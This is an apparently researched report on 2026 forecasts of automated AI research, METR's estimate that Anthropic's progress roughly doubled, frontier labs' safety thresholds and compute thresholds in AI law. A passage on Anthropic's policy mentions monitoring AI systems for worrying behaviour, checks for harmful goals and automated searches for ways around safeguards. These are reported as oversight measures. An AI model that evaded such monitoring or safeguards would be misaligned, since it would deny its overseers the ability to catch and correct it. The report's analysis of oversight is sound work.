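When the model came out, Kokotajlo's median for SAR was 2031. He had noticed that METR's trend had been steeper since 2024, but thought the cause was probably a temporary boost from companies scaling up reinforcement learning, so he expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average. He wrote that it was plausible, but not likely, that the faster trend was the start of the rise that theory predicts shortly before time horizons go to infinity.

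In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. METR had revised its measurements and tested more models, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second estimate is a guess, since nobody can measure the required horizon yet.

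The authors knew this guess was a weakness. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways of dating Automated Coder, one using company revenue and the other using coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In a simple version of the uplift method, (uplift − 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo thought that uplift was about 2, that (uplift − 1) doubled every five months, and that Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028.

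Anthropic's employees estimated the present uplift at 4 on average, while a METR experiment found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. If Kokotajlo's other two numbers are right, Automated Coder would arrive in about September 2027 with an uplift of 4, and in early 2030 with an uplift of 1.04.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But the methods were not independent. He chose the parameters for each one, and although he had not calculated the results beforehand, his general sense of how fast AI was moving could have influenced all of his choices.

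The August version also included the time a company needs to retrain a model before benefiting from better algorithms. This made very fast takeoffs less likely, much as a fixed delay removes the infinity from the equation that Li and colleagues studied. Kokotajlo now gave a 50% chance of SAR before 2029.

### The November 2026 revision

In early November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as they had before October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, this implies that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues call this a much bigger effect than a labour uplift of 1.7, which would mean that researchers got 1.7 times as much work done. When computing power limits experiments, progress speeds up by less than the increase in labour.

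Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven acceleration this large by November. Lifland and colleagues also adjusted the model to reproduce the rough trend of the AI 2027 story. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that the adjusted version did not reach 1.7 until about April 2027, so the real figure appeared to be five months ahead of the story.

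Lifland and colleagues then forecast SAR again with several simple methods and with the full model:

| Method | SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift reported by employees | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
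| Davidson's toy model, if software progress can accelerate without more computing power | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match an acceleration of 1.7 | February 2027 |

For research taste, the two dates differ because only one calculation allows for uncertainty in the parameters. For uplift per point, the later date follows from assuming that employees report their uplift accurately. The earlier date follows from assuming that AI did not meaningfully speed up research until the past year, which implies that the effect grew faster.

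The date in the last row comes from running the existing model many times and discarding every run that did not match the new estimate. Half of the remaining runs reached SAR by February 2027. This is earlier than the straight-line forecast because AI usually started with better research taste in these runs, about equal to a typical human researcher's in the median case, and because further automation could speed up progress. When runs also had to match an AI-driven acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, SAR came later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 was slower growth than in most of the runs that matched only the November figure.

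All the authors now think SAR is likely to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Kokotajlo's expected date for SAR has moved about four years earlier in eleven months, after moving later during 2025.

The authors looked for errors in the model's parameters and structure but reached no strong conclusion. The first possible error they list is that the model may have underestimated AI just short of Automated Coder, which could do most of the coding but not all of it.

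Davidson breaks the feedback loop into three links, each suggesting a different explanation. A given improvement in AI might supply more research labour than expected, extra labour might add more to total effort, or extra effort might produce more progress. He thinks the evidence mainly supports the first explanation, because two years' worth of progress on the Epoch index produced far more labour than he would have predicted. The evidence also counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless computing power grows faster too, since growth in training compute had not sped up. It doesn't rule out his more moderate worry that computing power will limit the acceleration later.

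### Should forecasters keep a model that was so surprised?

Discarding the runs that disagree with new data is a valid way to update a model's parameters if the model is sound. But it can't reveal that a model is unsound, because the probabilities of the remaining runs are always rescaled to total 100%, whether those runs were 40% of the original set or 4%. A forecaster therefore also has to compare how well the whole model and its rivals predicted the data.

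Suppose a forecaster was 80% confident in the AI Futures Model, which gave the observed acceleration a 4% chance. The other 20% was on a vague rival, such as "something important is missing from these models". It spread its predictions more widely and gave the acceleration a 20% chance. Bayes' rule gives

P(model | data) = (0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.20) = 0.032/0.072 = 44%

The forecaster should now think the model is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. If the model had given the acceleration only a 1% chance, the forecaster's confidence in the model would fall to 17%.

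This changes the forecast considerably. If, for example, the filtered model gives an 85% chance of SAR by the end of 2027 and the vague rival gives 35%, someone who filtered the model but stayed 80% confident in it would forecast 75%. Someone whose confidence fell to 44% would forecast 57%.

The calculation depends on the rival, and it is easy to invent one afterwards that fits exactly what happened. If the acceleration had also had only a 4% chance under the rival, confidence in the model would not have changed. A fair comparison needs a rival whose prediction somebody wrote down in advance, or one vague enough that it clearly was not fitted to the result.

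The acceleration of 1.7 is also an estimate. METR got values from 1.1 to 2.9 for the total speed-up when it changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. If AI was responsible for 80% of the extra speed in each case, which is itself a guess, the AI-driven acceleration was between 1.1 and 2.5. If the forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the true acceleration was low enough for the August model to have predicted it at least as well as its rival did, confidence in the August model falls only to about 55%.

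Lower confidence in the model is a reason to widen the range of dates for SAR in both directions, not necessarily to expect SAR later. The model's error in August was to predict too little acceleration, and whatever it left out might speed things up further. Lifland and colleagues did not rely on the filtered model alone, and their own forecast of "2027" is less precise than the model's median of February. But they do not appear to have published how far their confidence in the model fell.

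Forecasters could also test whether the simulations that passed the filter did so for the right reason. These simulations have strong feedback from AI to research, so they should also predict other things that can be checked within months, such as how quickly AI's research taste improves. If they match the acceleration figure of 1.7 but get these other predictions wrong, they probably matched it by accident.

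### Arguments against a fast takeoff

Well before the November revision, the philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that an intelligence explosion is doubtful because good ideas become harder to find, a shortage of any one input can hold back the rest, and physical limits end every period of rapid growth. He also noted that exponential growth in computing power had often produced only linear gains on measures such as chess ratings.

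Computer chips are a standard example of ideas getting harder to find. According to the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, sustaining Moore's law took about 18 times as much research effort by 2014 as in the early 1970s. But chip density doubled about 21 times in that period, while research effort doubled only about four times, so r was roughly 5. Ideas were getting harder to find, but not nearly fast enough to bring r below 1. For AI software, r could be much lower. Thorstad's evidence does show that researchers have to measure r instead of assuming that smarter AI always improves itself faster.

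Linear gains on a test can also understate gains in useful work. Davidson's estimate illustrates how a steady rise on the Epoch index may produce a rapidly growing amount of research labour. Physical limits will certainly matter eventually, but that does not establish whether growth would stop before or after superintelligence.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is also sceptical about AI improving itself. In a 2014 essay, Naam argued that creating a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard. For example, if the difficulty rises with the square of intelligence, each step takes longer than the last, even though a smarter AI is doing the work. This corresponds to r below 1. However, research effort may rise faster than intelligence if a company can also run more copies of each new AI.

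Naam's comparison with real work gives a separate reason to doubt AI 2027. At 80% success, the time horizons in the original story are 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times as long as Google's. These ratios share the problems of Naam's other comparisons, especially the effect of a few impossible tasks. They would also count less against the 2026 forecasts that use research uplift directly, since those forecasts don't need to assume that a time horizon measured on tests carries over to real projects.

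Tadepalli (2026) replies more directly to the revision in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. Tadepalli had at first largely accepted METR's findings, but came to think that more computing power for experiments explained much of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as a large part of the explanation, but had not ruled out the same for experiments. In a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, having twice as much computing power for experiments as the trend implied would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. AI and everything else would then account for a factor of about 1.5 (1.9/1.24). Tadepalli thinks companies would be very likely to buy more computing power for experiments once AI made their researchers more productive.

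If so, AI still indirectly caused part of the extra speed, because the company bought the computers in response to better AI. But buying computers requires money and chips, so it cannot keep accelerating as easily as software progress can. The filtered model would then have kept simulations with too much feedback from software, and its date for SAR would be too early.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI has raised labour as much as the 1.7 figure requires. In Greenblatt's model, researchers would have to work about seven times as fast for AI to speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.6. Tadepalli calculates that a company with that uplift would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. Tadepalli converts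 this into an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%.

The survey is good evidence against an uplift of seven at OpenAI, but 1.3 is probably too low, because the survey compares the best AI with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, rather than with no AI. The answers also may not apply to Anthropic. Tadepalli thinks the true effect was a little larger than 10–12%.

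Google DeepMind's public models caught up during the autumn of 2026. Tadepalli takes this as evidence against a large effect from AI, because if AI that companies keep for their own use were driving progress, the companies with the best internal AI should pull further ahead. Tadepalli accepts, however, that the gap between internal models may not have closed.

Even if SAR arrives in 2027, TED-AI may not follow quickly. Computers can check many results in AI research, while progress in law or medicine may require data that takes years to collect. METR studied only AI research, so its study provides no evidence about the step from SAR to TED-AI. Tadepalli is right to separate the two milestones, and Lifland and colleagues' wide range of 35–65% for TED-AI suggests that they also consider this step uncertain.

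Forecasters had already disagreed about whether automating AI research would accelerate it. In a pilot study reported in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), AI experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical even then. Both groups agreed that AI beating humans on a set of day-long research tasks would not be very informative, because many of them already expected it by 2027. A measured acceleration like METR's is closer to what they disagreed about.

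Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to it had arrived by the end of 2028. Because small differences in acceleration can move the date a long way, he considers a plan inadequate if it depends on having time beyond 2027 or if it fails when the crucial events come later. This is good advice for anyone using the AI Futures Model, whose authors moved their dates by years in both directions between 2025 and 2026.

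### Scoring past forecasts

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) have also checked their AI 2027 scenario against events. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. The figure depends on how one combines the predictions. Averaging them individually instead of by category gave 75% even in February, and the median was 84%.

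At 65% of the pace, the story's takeoff, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The 65% figure is an average that includes company revenue, computing power, test scores and AI's effect on research. AI's effect on research was the furthest behind, at 17% of the predicted pace, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began. By November, they estimated that AI's effect on the pace of progress was five months ahead of the story. If that estimate is right, the forecasters had measured the most important variable badly, and the scorecard had obscured it by averaging it with the others just before it changed.

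A review of the earlier models found a similar weakness. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 report card on Davidson's model by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data since 2020. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes the results. Cotra and Davidson had predicted spending on AI and the price of computing power fairly well, but they expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and the actual rate was 200%. Over five years, algorithms improved 243-fold instead of fourfold. Cotra's figure had come mainly from a single paper about one image-recognition task. The models' structure may have been sound, but this one poorly measured parameter made their forecast dates many years too late.

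Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd in a March 2025 article that extrapolated from trends. For the most part, only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and not by much. Someone who took what they predicted for the next six months and expected it to take six to 18 months would have done well.

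This is a reason to distrust forecasts that assume a return to slower progress, but it is not a reason to take company leaders' predictions about takeoff at face value. Todd's comparison covers a single period in which AI improved unusually fast. Optimists look like good forecasters in such a period, just as someone who always predicted a stable peso looked good before 1976. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, raises a related concern about Kokotajlo, whose 2021 story about the years to 2026 got much of the technology right but most of its political and cultural predictions wrong. Nardo expects politics and economics to matter more from now on, so a good record on technology may be less useful.

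Epoch AI's comparison scored several curves, including a hyperbola, the shape that strong feedback would produce. A pair of straight lines scored better, so the comparison gave no clear sign that progress was speeding up continuously. These results do not rule out the AI Futures Model, in which most of the feedback comes when AI is close to replacing human researchers. But the model's forecast of an intelligence explosion still rests mainly on assumptions about that stage.

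## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

The AI Futures Project could revise its forecasts soon after METR reported on Anthropic. An AI company needs much longer to change how it works, so it has to decide in advance how much acceleration would matter and how it would respond. Anthropic has tried to do this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the risks of more capable models. In November 2026, Anthropic determined that it had met the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research.

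### Test intervals and safety margins

When Anthropic published the first version of the policy in September 2023, one of its main concerns was that a model might become dangerous between tests. It promised to test its models each time their effective compute grew fourfold, even during training. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Anthropic also promised to test them every three months to catch gains from better tools and from fine-tuning, the further training that follows the main run.

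Anthropic aimed to design tests that would give a warning while a model's effective compute still had to grow sixfold to reach the dangerous level. If a model narrowly avoided the warning, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test and still have to grow by another factor of 1.5 to reach that level. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a similar aim of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning.

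Spacing tests by effective compute works at any pace, provided the company can measure it. But the time left for a response depends on the pace. In the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a sixfold margin lasts

12 × ln 6 / ln 35 = 6 months

If progress doubles, effective compute grows 35² times in a year, and the same margin lasts three months.

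| Pace of progress | Growth in a year | Time to use up a sixfold margin | Growth in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rate | 35-fold | 6 months | 2.4-fold |
| Twice the old rate | 1,225-fold | 3 months | 5.9-fold |
| Three times the old rate | 43,000-fold | 2 months | 14-fold |

The last column shows the risk of testing at fixed calendar intervals. At twice the old rate, three months of progress use up almost the whole margin. At three times the old rate, a model could go from just below the warning level to more than double the dangerous level between two tests. These figures overstate the danger, because Anthropic used calendar intervals only for gains from fine-tuning and tools, which are part of the total progress. But the October 2024 version lengthened the interval to six months, and Anthropic still used calendar time because it had no better way to measure those gains.

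Testing more often would catch a dangerous model sooner but wouldn't speed up the response. A company that needs five months to tighten its security can do so within a six-month margin but not a three-month one. As on the Thames, the trigger has to come earlier when change is faster.

### The threshold of July 2026

Anthropic's October 2024 policy also treated a change of pace as a danger in itself. It set a threshold at two years' worth of average progress in one year, or roughly 1,000-fold growth in effective compute. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes the version that took effect in July 2026, which Anthropic can meet in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other concerns the pace of progress and has several conditions:

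- Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year.
- It measures this against the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and against the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help.
- AI's automation of research or engineering plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

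The last condition helps distinguish a feedback loop from a single jump, such as a company might get from adopting a new training method. The threshold is also higher because it compares progress with the fastest earlier pace rather than the average. If the fastest sustained pace was 1.3 times the average, progress has to reach 2.6 times the average to meet the threshold.

Once it meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development activity and use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. It calls this "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of whether its models have developed harmful goals. Its staff should become better at finding ways around its safeguards than everyone in its bug-bounty programmes combined. Its risk reports should describe progress on these measures, with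 outside review.

None of these measures slows the research. Anthropic also has more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but according to Zinner it wrote that it could not commit to following them unilaterally. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that by 6 October it had already reached one of its goals, with an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards. Anthropic compared the system with bug bounties for its biological weapons filters.

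### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also include thresholds for AI that improves AI. The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's.

| Company | Threshold for the pace of progress | Threshold for a model's abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the fastest sustained pace without much AI help | Could replace all research scientists and engineers at competitive cost |
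| OpenAI ("Critical" level) | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A superhuman research scientist |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially faster than historical rates, because of AI | Could do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost |

OpenAI's threshold for pace is much higher than Anthropic's. It is five times the 2024 pace, so OpenAI would still be a factor of 2.5 short if its pace doubled. OpenAI also has to wait several months to confirm the change, and four months at the threshold pace would produce as much progress as 20 months at the 2024 pace. OpenAI reaches its earlier "High" level when AI helps each researcher, relative to 2024, as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would.

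OpenAI's response is stricter than Anthropic's. It committed to strengthen security at the High level and, at the Critical level, to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind recommends stronger security at both of its thresholds. In February 2025 it gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantial acceleration, but the September version has no number, which leaves the company more room to decide when the threshold applies.

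### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. They interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

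The 1.9-fold acceleration that the AI Futures Project used comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It is the ratio of the rate of progress since October 2025 to the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If we treat that interval as a probability distribution, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. METR estimated that the overall pace on well-specified tasks was about twice the old rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

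The result depends on which models METR includes. With models from all developers, the acceleration is only 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was one jump, with the release of Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. Recent internal models helped raise the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

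AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. This fairly summarizes the central estimate, but it mainly covers tasks with clear answers. METR considered the link between these tasks and broader abilities uncertain, and noted that AI was reaching the top of the scale on more and more of Anthropic's tests.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the extra speed in October 2026, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". According to Lorica, METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

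Anthropic redacted evidence that included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The public version therefore includes METR's judgement that AI caused most of the acceleration, but omits most of the reasons for that judgement.

### Why doubled progress may need a tenfold labour uplift

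To double the pace of progress, AI has to speed up researchers much more than twofold. Cotra estimates how much more in three steps.

AI in this calculation speeds up software research but not the growth of training compute. Suppose that training compute and software contribute g_C and g_S to the growth rate of effective compute. If the total doubles while g_C stays the same, software has to grow x times as fast, where

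g_C + x·g_S = 2(g_C + g_S)

x = 2 + g_C/g_S

x is 3 if software and compute contribute equally, and 2.5 if software contributes twice as much as compute. Cotra also gives 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The second step accounts for the computing power that experiments need. If computing power matters as much as labour and AI adds none of it, labour has to rise by a factor of x² to multiply the pace by x. This gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times.

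Finally, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster at the new pace. Growth in staff and computing power no longer makes up for this, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing. Cotra puts the present uplift at perhaps 10, with wide uncertainty.

Suppose software used to double once a year and now improves 2.5 times as fast. This requires an initial uplift of 2.5², or 6.25. Suppose also that research gets twice as hard each time software doubles. After three months at the new pace, software is 0.375 doublings ahead of the old trend, so research is 1.3 times harder than it would have been. Labour has to rise by a further factor of 1.3² to maintain the pace, which brings the uplift to about 10.5. After six months, it would be nearly 18.

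The result is more sensitive to the middle step. If the pace of software progress is proportional to labour raised to the power a, the initial uplift is x^(1/a):

| Importance of labour (a) | Software twice as fast | Software 2.5 times as fast | Software three times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |

Nobody has measured *a* well enough to choose between these rows, so the calculation makes a large uplift plausible but does not establish that it is 10. An uplift of about 10 would be like giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside the company. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate and would duplicate one another's work.

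Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12. This is weak support, since people are poor at estimating how much AI helps them. In a METR (2026) survey, respondents reported that AI made them three times as fast but made their work a median of only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR suspected that even these figures might be too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026) considers an uplift of four at Anthropic very unlikely.

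Anthropic also reported that a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone gave an uplift above two, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. These figures make an uplift of two more plausible than one of ten, but AI may also help with parts of research that produce little code.

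### How Anthropic came to declare the threshold met

In its August 2026 risk report, which covered February to July, Anthropic wrote that Claude produced a "large majority" of its new code (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026) but that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best tests had become too easy (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

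The private version of the report was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2, and that Anthropic considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR read this version and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. The difference of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty, so "not yet by a factor of 2" misled readers about how close Anthropic was to the threshold.

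In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by then. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and it revised its account of the threshold in three successive filings:

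| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

Cotra, writing on 6 November, thought METR's findings already satisfied the policy. Four days later, Anthropic gave a different reason for its determination, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones. The day before, in its safety report on the new Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's future research.

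### What Anthropic has done since

The day before its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of its safety policy, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). It had not yet finished a policy on the pace of research, though it had announced plans for one in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes the planned policy as an addition to rules about releasing dangerous models. Anthropic therefore declared the threshold met about two months before its target date for deciding how to manage the pace.

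In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November, he proposed a law with "speed limits" on AI improving itself and announced some voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

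Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days inadequate and imagines a runaway that takes six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait. At the present pace, this first step can offset little of the acceleration, but it lets Anthropic test whether such a rule is workable.

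Journalists emphasised different parts of the announcement. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, led with the delay in training, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A delay in training holds back the model that would speed up later research, whereas a pause in release protects the public from misuse but still lets the company use the unreleased model to build the next one.

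### Is the threshold well designed?

People can agree on how fast Anthropic is progressing and still disagree about whether it has met the threshold, because the policy does not give a number for the baseline. In METR's central figures, progress in October was 1.9 times the old rate, which someone could reasonably call a doubling. But if AI caused 80% of the increase, other factors alone would have raised the pace to 1.18 times the old rate, and October's progress was only 1.6 times as fast as that (1.9/1.18).

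The measured acceleration also depends on the choice of baseline period. METR noted that the acceleration could look too large if progress before October 2025 was unusually slow. But coding agents were already helping engineers in 2025, so the baseline may include some acceleration from AI, which would make the later acceleration look too small. Anthropic could resolve part of this uncertainty by publishing its baseline in index points per month before it next assesses the threshold.

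Measurements of progress also lag behind the research. By the time a new model shows that the trend has changed, the research behind it is finished and the next model may be in training. If Anthropic crossed the threshold by 15 July, it took nearly four months to declare this, enough time for almost eight months of progress at the old rate. Its policy allows for the lag by counting expected as well as observed acceleration, and Anthropic used that provision in November.

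Acting on expected acceleration gives more warning, but it makes the trigger harder to check. Anyone with the test scores can recalculate a measured acceleration, whereas an expected one depends on the company's forecasting model, which may fail as the pace changes. Anthropic has not announced which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and its forecasts for future models were among the evidence it did not let METR describe publicly. A sensible compromise would be to act on the forecast and publish it, or at least give it to an outside evaluator, so that someone can compare it with the results.

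Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has met the threshold, and it has a lot of money at stake. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the October filing that using AI to improve AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan. Techkoll reports that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, accuses Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable AI while telling investors that self-improvement is their competitive advantage.

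Anthropic declared the threshold met just before its shares went on sale, although current models alone did not clearly require it to. This counts against the simplest suspicion, that a company will always deny crossing its own threshold. But a company selling shares has a legal duty to disclose important risks, and some investors will regard faster research as good news. The declaration also committed Anthropic to little spending or delay, so it is not strong evidence of what the company would do if the policy required a halt.

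METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. It also found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that was not in the report.

An evaluator inside the company can also check evidence that the company will not publish. METR was free to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted information and to share its main conclusions about risk. Readers therefore know more than they would from Anthropic's own statements, but they have to trust METR's judgement.

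METR's independence has limits as well. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, and one member of the team turned down a job offer from the company. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed all of this and acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

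Amodei proposes a law requiring companies to embed evaluators with access like an employee's, which Anthropic has already begun to do voluntarily. Such a law would make evaluators less dependent on a company's goodwill, especially if it also limited what the company could redact. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress could subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report without waiting for such a law.

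## Compute thresholds in AI law

Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, relying partly on forecasts that outsiders can't check. Lawmakers have mostly wanted a test that leaves less to judgement, so they identify advanced AI models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year were below California's threshold.

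### Why lawmakers count operations

For a language model, a common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European line and below the Californian one. The developer chooses both figures before training starts, so it knows in advance which rules will apply. Nobody can test what a model is able to do until it exists.

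The rule depends on a forecast that a model's ability rises with its training compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) reported that a model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting text, was roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute. Ten times as much compute therefore cut the loss by about 11%.

A fixed threshold works only under a stronger assumption than this, that a given ability will continue to require about the same number of operations. Otherwise, models below the threshold will eventually be able to do what only models above it could do before.

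### The two laws and how to change them

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Legal effect | Presumption that the model has "high-impact capabilities" | Definition of a "frontier model" |
| Status | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers from August 2026 | In force since January 2026 |
| Who can change the number | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The state legislature, by passing a new law |
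| How often | Whenever necessary | Recommendations every year |
| How fast | Three months for objections, extendable by three | No deadline for acting on a recommendation |
| Other ways to cover a model | Its abilities, or a decision by the Commission | None |

In the EU, a company whose model exceeds the compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. Unless it successfully argues that the model is an exception, the company must also assess and reduce the model's risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

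SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. It places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

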